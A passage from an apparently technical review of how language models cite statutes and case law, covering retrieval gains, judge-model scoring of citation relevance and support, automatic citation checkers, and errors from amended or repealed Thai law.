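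More searching doesn't help a model that can't use the results. Of the 33 models on the leaderboard, 27 scored higher with the search tool than from memory, by 0.21 to 2.60 points. The six that scored lower were OpenThai 2.0 Legal and the five 8B models. Most of these six rarely or never used the tool, but Pathumma did use it and still scored 0.25 points lower.

### When the right provisions are already in the prompt

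When models in the Thai test were given the right provisions directly, as perfect retrieval would do, the proprietary models scored between 5.36 and 8.04 out of 10 and the open-weight models between 1.90 and 6.38. No 8B model scored above 2.77, so for most of the models that developers can afford to fine-tune, finding the law is not enough. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the top open-weight model, did as well when it searched for the law (6.39) as when it was given the court's sections (6.38).

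False references can also persist when the right statutes are in the prompt. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, from April 2026, tested three older models on 21 essay questions. In two conditions, the prompt included sample answers to other questions, and one of these also included the relevant statute articles. A researcher with legal training compiled the articles by hand, so search errors did not affect the results. A law graduate checked every reference to a law or precedent.

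| Model | False references, sample answers only | False references, sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

The rate of false references fell for all three models, but only Claude 3 Opus came close to eliminating them. GPT-4o made one more false reference than before, and its rate fell only because it cited more sources. With the statutes in its prompt, o3 still averaged six false references per answer.

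The figures combine laws and precedents, but the prompt supplied only laws. Across the whole study, 295 of the 676 false references were to precedents, which statute text can't correct directly. The study doesn't break the figures down by both prompt and type of source, so false references to statutes may have fallen more than the table suggests. The examiners' comments also suggest that supplying statutes reduced statute errors. Examiners mentioned missing or incorrect statutes in 11 of the 32 answers they commented on when the prompt had no statutes, and in 6 of 36 when it did.

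Better references did not always produce better essays. Claude 3 Opus improved from 30.4 to 37.1 points out of 100, while o3 and GPT-4o each gained about one point. Examiners still often criticised how the models applied the law to the facts.

*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a larger German study, found similarly modest gains from retrieval. It used 81 practice cases in public law, each requiring a full legal opinion. Without retrieval, 32 models scored between 4.81 and 76.42 out of 100. The study then gave seven of the models statutes found by eight different search set-ups. The largest gain was 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any set-up.

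Weak search explains part of this. A reference solution cites 52 provisions on average, typically from about a dozen laws, and the best set-up found only 24% of them even when it supplied fifty results. In the Ontario test, by contrast, the program chose from 358 provisions. Zubaer and colleagues also supplied the statutes that the reference solution cites. This raised recall to 91%, but scores still rose by only 2 to 6 points. These scores measure the whole essay, so they do not contradict the Ontario result that retrieval makes citations much more accurate.

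Retrieval probably helps most when a model has learned little of the relevant law. In the Thai test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 without search and gained only 0.38 points with it, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash started at 3.79 and gained 2.60.

In the German study, the models that recited statutes best from memory also wrote the best essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the 32 models. Zubaer and colleagues point out that this correlation does not show that knowing the text causes better essays, and they did not fine-tune any models to test this. A stronger model is likely to be better at both tasks, so training models to memorise the law may not improve their essays. In the Chinese labour-law experiment, SFT improved a model's recitation but made it worse at citing the one provision that fits a scenario.

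## Checking that the citation supports the answer and was in force

An answer can quote a real provision word for word and still mislead the reader. The provision may be irrelevant to the question, the advice may not follow from it, or the legislature may have since amended it. A checker has to confirm that the provision applies to the question, supports the advice and was in force on the relevant date.

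### Relevance to the question

Suppose the residential tenant from the deposit example gets an answer that perfectly quotes Section 58, the rule for business premises. Hu and colleagues measure this kind of error with the relevance score from the earlier tables, which they call the Statute Relevance Rate. The language model that acts as judge uses one of two scales from 0 to 10:

- A correctly quoted provision gets 10 if it answers the user's question directly, 5 if it is somewhat related and gives some help, and 0 if it is unrelated.
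- A hallucinated one gets 10 if its content falls within the reference provision without obvious contradictions, and 0 if it is unrelated to that provision or contradicts it.

Section 58 would probably get a relevance score of about 5, since it also deals with deposits. The text of Section 31 under the wrong number could get 10, although the Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate (NHSR) counts it as a failure. The relevance score is deliberately lenient here, because a statute with a small error can still give the user correct legal knowledge. But a high score doesn't mean the reader could find the provision.

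Three lawyers rated 100 answers to validate the score. The Spearman correlation between their average ratings and the judge model's was 0.820, where 1 means both rank the answers in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. That is good enough to separate fitting provisions from irrelevant ones, but it is weaker support for small differences between two models. The judge model could give higher scores to one model's style and still agree with the lawyers on most of a mixed sample.

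### Support for the advice

Suppose an answer correctly quotes Section 31, which gives the landlord 60 days to return the deposit, and then warns that the tenant will lose the money unless they claim it within 60 days. The provision is real and relevant, but it doesn't support the warning, because the deadline applies to the landlord.

Hu and colleagues look for such errors with a second score, Legal Claim Truthfulness. GPT-4-turbo compares the answer's advice with the reference provision and gives it up to 5 points, which the researchers double.

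| Relation of the advice to the reference provision | Points | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| The provision expressly prohibits it | 0 | 0 |
| The advice partly contradicts the provision | 1 | 2 |
| The provision neither supports nor contradicts it | 3 | 6 |
| The provision supports it mildly or indirectly | 4 | 8 |
| The provision supports it directly, or the advice explicitly mentions the provision | 5 | 10 |

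So advice that the provision doesn't address at all gets 6 out of 10, which helps explain why all 16 models and training variants in the study score between 8.4 and 9.3. The averages also don't distinguish between very different kinds of failure. A lawyer would much prefer a model that gives advice the provision doesn't address in 37.5% of its answers to one that recommends something illegal in 15%, but both would average 8.5 if the rest of their answers were perfect.

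Advice can qualify for the top category just by mentioning the provision, so the warning to the tenant could earn full marks for naming Section 31 even if it misstates what the section requires.

Agreement with the lawyers was weaker than for relevance, with a Spearman correlation of 0.617. Differences of a few hundredths of a point, such as that between GLM4's 9.04 after DPO and 9.08 after HIPO, are therefore not informative.

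The study also used GPT-4-turbo to choose between pairs of answers, and the trained GLM4 model won or drew against GPT-4o more than 75% of the time. This comparison is even less useful for judging citations because the judge is instructed to ignore whether the cited law is real. It gives up to 2 of 8 points for the law's relevance and 1 point if the answer cites no law, so an invented but relevant law scores higher than no citation.

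### Matching citations to steps of reasoning

A single score for an answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Lawyers often describe applying a rule as a syllogism, an argument from two premises to a conclusion. In the deposit example, the major premise is the rule that a landlord must return a deposit within 60 days. The minor premise is that the tenant left four months ago and the landlord still has the money. The conclusion is that the landlord must pay.

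Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CitaLaw*, a benchmark for Chinese law, use this structure to score answers and citations. They took 500 short questions from the public and 500 longer ones from the national bar exam. A program then adds the citations to each answer:

1. It retrieves a law article from a collection of about 50,000.
2. It selects the sentences in the answer that contain a legal term or name a legal entity.
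3. It attaches the article to the sentence closest to it in meaning.
4. A Chinese legal model, DISC-LawLLM, estimates how strongly the article entails the sentence, meaning how far the sentence follows from it.

For the bar exam questions, the program also attaches up to three court cases. Another model, Qwen2, splits each case and the matching sentence into the circumstances, the illegal act and the legal decision. DISC-LawLLM scores each part separately, so a case can match the answer on the facts but not on the outcome. Statute articles get a single score.

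A similar breakdown would be useful for statutes, because scoring the legal consequence and the condition separately would show which one doesn't fit. In the answer that quotes Section 58, the consequence fits, because the landlord must return the deposit, but the condition doesn't, because the tenant didn't rent business premises.

On questions from the public, Llama 3 8B scored 67.4 out of 100 for article support when it answered from memory and 86.7 when its prompt contained retrieved articles. Qwen2 7B's score rose from 72.4 to 77.6 under the same change, and to 82.8 when the model first answered from memory and then revised its answer using articles that matched both the question and the draft.

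Models that had seen no articles scored surprisingly high when answering from memory because the program chooses both the article and the sentence after the model has finished. The score therefore measures whether the program can find law that fits the answer, not whether the model cited the right law.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the automatic steps with human judgments. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.79 for sorting text into the three parts and, on 50 bar exam questions, 0.69 for rating entailment. Entailment scores dropped when they replaced DISC-LawLLM with another legal model, HanFei, as the judge, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

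### How well checkers find misdescribed law

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often automatic checkers detect a citation that doesn't support a claim. Both use US court decisions, so they provide only indirect evidence about statutes.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, and only 42 were correct. The checkers had to mark every false passage in a test set of 390 texts, and could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

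Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, had the best overall result, with an F1 of 68.8%. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it marked did contain errors. GPT-5 found more errors (84.4%) but raised many more false alarms, so its F1 was only 55.0%. The table shows the share of each type of error that three of the six systems found.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B |
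|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100.0% | 93.5% | 58.1% |
| Name belongs to a different case | 100.0% | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 45.8% |

Wrong page numbers in case citations had the lowest detection rate for five of the six systems, although Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect. Page numbers are hard to check because many are available only in commercial databases. A checker for statutes wouldn't have this problem, since the text of a statute includes its section numbers. Misrepresented content may therefore be the hardest error to detect in statute citations.

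False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain an error. If only 5% of the citations in a document were wrong, and the checkers flagged correct citations as often as in the benchmark, then by a rough calculation about nine in ten of GPT-5's warnings and two in three of Claude Code's would be false. Today's best models are newer and may well do better.

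Incomplete lists cause some false alarms, as they did the low Ukrainian scores described earlier. The test set contains 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere for confirmation.

The second benchmark gives models the right source, so they don't have to search for it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) generated 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each model received the full decision and one claim, and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found in the text. They created refuted claims by, for example, reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. For "not found" claims, they added something plausible that isn't in the decision, such as a precedent the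 court never cited.

Accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash apparently also wrote the claims, which may have given it an advantage. The seven models were worse at noticing missing support than contradiction, accepting 15.4% of the "not found" claims as supported but only 4.3% of the refuted ones. Llama 3.3 accepted nearly half of the "not found" claims.

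Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. But a simple majority vote might not help much. On 158 claims, or 4.7%, at least four models were wrong, so a vote could be about 95% accurate, slightly below the best single model.

One of the hardest claims describes a case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, without describing the offence. The benchmark labels the claim "not found", but most of the models classified it as supported, presumably because their training data covered the section. Many lawyers would also accept the claim, since the description is accurate. It is still risky for a checker to rely on a model's recall of a section, which may be wrong or out of date.

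A section of a statute is usually much shorter than a court decision, which should make it easier to check. But a checker given only the cited section would miss an exception elsewhere in the act, like the one for foreign embassies in the Canadian example.

### Law that has changed since

In a 1996 bankruptcy case, Thailand's Supreme Court had to decide whether someone who had bought property from the debtor could pay the debtor's creditors. At the time, section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act protected certain good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections", 114 and 115. A 1999 amendment replaced that phrase with "Section 115". The court had revoked the sale under section 114, so the answer depends on which version of section 116 a model uses, even though section 116 is the correct citation in either case.

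Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked how often Thai law changes after a court has cited it. They compared the text of the sections cited in 156,650 decisions of four courts, as of the day of each decision, with the text on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the legislature had since amended or repealed at least one cited section. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016.

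A decision is counted in these figures if even one section it cites has changed, so they don't mean that half of all citations are out of date. In the benchmark built from these decisions, 71% of the items involve changed law, but about 65% of the individual citations are still current.

Questions about current law go out of date more slowly. The original NitiBench was built on the statutes of 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in its main question set were outdated. One of these citations concerns the minimum age for marriage, which the marriage equality act changed in 2025.

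To measure the effect on answers, Akarajaradwong and colleagues put the sections the court had relied on into the prompt. Each of 13 open-weight models answered 1,670 items twice, once with the version in force on the date of the decision and once with the current version. If the legislature had repealed a section, the prompt with the current version had no text for it. The table shows how many points the models lost on the ten-point bar exam scale when given the current version.

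| What happened to the cited law | Items | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| All amended items | 759 | 0.25 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Using the current text mostly weakened the reasoning and less often changed the outcome. The share of answers that agreed with the court fell from 59.2% to 57.6% for amended law and from 58.4% to 53.9% for repealed law. By comparison, including any statute text in the prompt added between 0.8 and 2.4 points.

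Stronger models lost more points. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while the 8B models lost at most 0.19 on amended law. This is probably because stronger models rely more on the text in their prompts, so the wrong text misleads them more.

Where the rule had changed, citation F1 fell by only 0.04, because the models still cited the right section numbers. An evaluation or training reward based on citation F1 would therefore miss most of this loss. Citation F1 is better at detecting missing repealed law. Across all items, Muse Glimmer's citation F1 was 0.88 when given the law in force and 0.74 when given the current text. Repealed sections probably account for most of that gap, since a model can't easily cite a section missing from its prompt.

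The size of an amendment is a poor guide to its effect. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measure the distance between an old text a and a new text b as

d(a, b) = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

where T is the set of all three-character sequences in a text. The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts that share no sequence. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" in a section of 300 characters gives a distance of only about 0.02, but it halves the landlord's deadline. In the experiment, changes of wording cost almost nothing even when they were large. Changes of rule cost 0.21 points when the edit was smaller than the median and 0.54 when it was larger. Size therefore matters to some extent, but only if the rule changed.

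A search tool can supply the right version of a statute if its index includes it. When the tool searched the law in force at the time instead of the current law, scores rose by 0.11 points on amended items and 0.47 on repealed ones. The gain was smaller than when the prompt included the sections, partly because the search found the court's sections only 48% of the time. Models that rarely searched gained almost nothing. The test was also easier in one respect than real use, because the program already had the date of each decision. A real user may not mention when the events took place, so the system would have to ask.

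Few benchmarks can detect this problem. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, 10 give the date of every item and 9 record the version of the statute. By their count, none grades whether a model used the right version. That count may be slightly too strict, since Fan and colleagues ask models to recite articles of Chinese law as they stood in a given year. But their task tests recall of a dated text, not whether a model picks the right version for a dispute.

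### Updating a trained model

A fine-tuned model that answers from memory relies on the law as it stood in its training data. If the legislature shortens the landlord's deadline from 60 days to 30, the model will still write 60, and its citation to Section 31 will pass a check that the section exists. NHSR might not catch the error either. If the database contains old versions without dates, the outdated quotation passes. If the database contains only current law, the outdated quotation fails, but so does a correct quotation of the old rule in an answer about a dispute that arose under it.

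The most direct remedy is to correct the training set and train again. At the Thai rate of 2.3% in two years, about 370 of Hu and colleagues' 16,032 examples would need correction, assuming one citation per example. Their supervised fine-tuning took about two hours, so computing time is a minor obstacle. But a new code can change far more of the law at once, as China's Civil Code did in 2021.

LoRA makes part of this easier because the developer can discard the old added matrices and train new ones on the corrected examples. This removes the outdated law the model learned in fine-tuning, but not what it learned earlier. The original training text may contain the 60-day rule hundreds of times, in judgments and legal guides, and the 30-day rule hardly at all. Fine-tuning then has to overcome the model's strong tendency to give the old number.

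Training only on the amended provisions is quicker but riskier. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unfamiliar facts can make a model's other answers less accurate.

Replacing the old rule everywhere would also be a mistake, because it still governs some disputes. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases in the Thai benchmark, the court applied law that the legislature has since repealed. A model trained only on the current narcotics code would learn the wrong law for nearly all of them. Training examples need dates so that the model learns to answer 60 days for a tenant who left before the amendment took effect and 30 days for one who left afterwards. Preference training could use the same two answers in two pairs, preferring the 60-day answer when the question gives the earlier date and the 30-day answer when it gives the later one.

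A system with retrieval avoids much of this work, provided its database keeps the old versions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recommend that the search program select the version by date, so that the model doesn't have to. The model must still follow the supplied text when that text conflicts with what the model learned in training. Training can discourage this if every example pairs Section 31 with 60 days, because the model can then learn the number without using the prompt. A developer could counter this by including both versions of a section in the training prompts, each with its matching answer.

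A good test of an updated model would include questions about the new rule, the old rule on an earlier date, and provisions that didn't change. None of the fine-tuning studies on Chinese, Thai and Ontario law covered earlier reports testing a model this way before and after an amendment. Some newer benchmarks could provide material for such a test. Akarajaradwong and colleagues list nine benchmarks that record statute versions, including LeKUBE, a 2024 benchmark for updating legal knowledge in Chinese law. They also cite recent studies that add dates to questions about German statutes, follow versions of the French tax code, and compare Chinese judgments from before and after the 2021 Civil Code.
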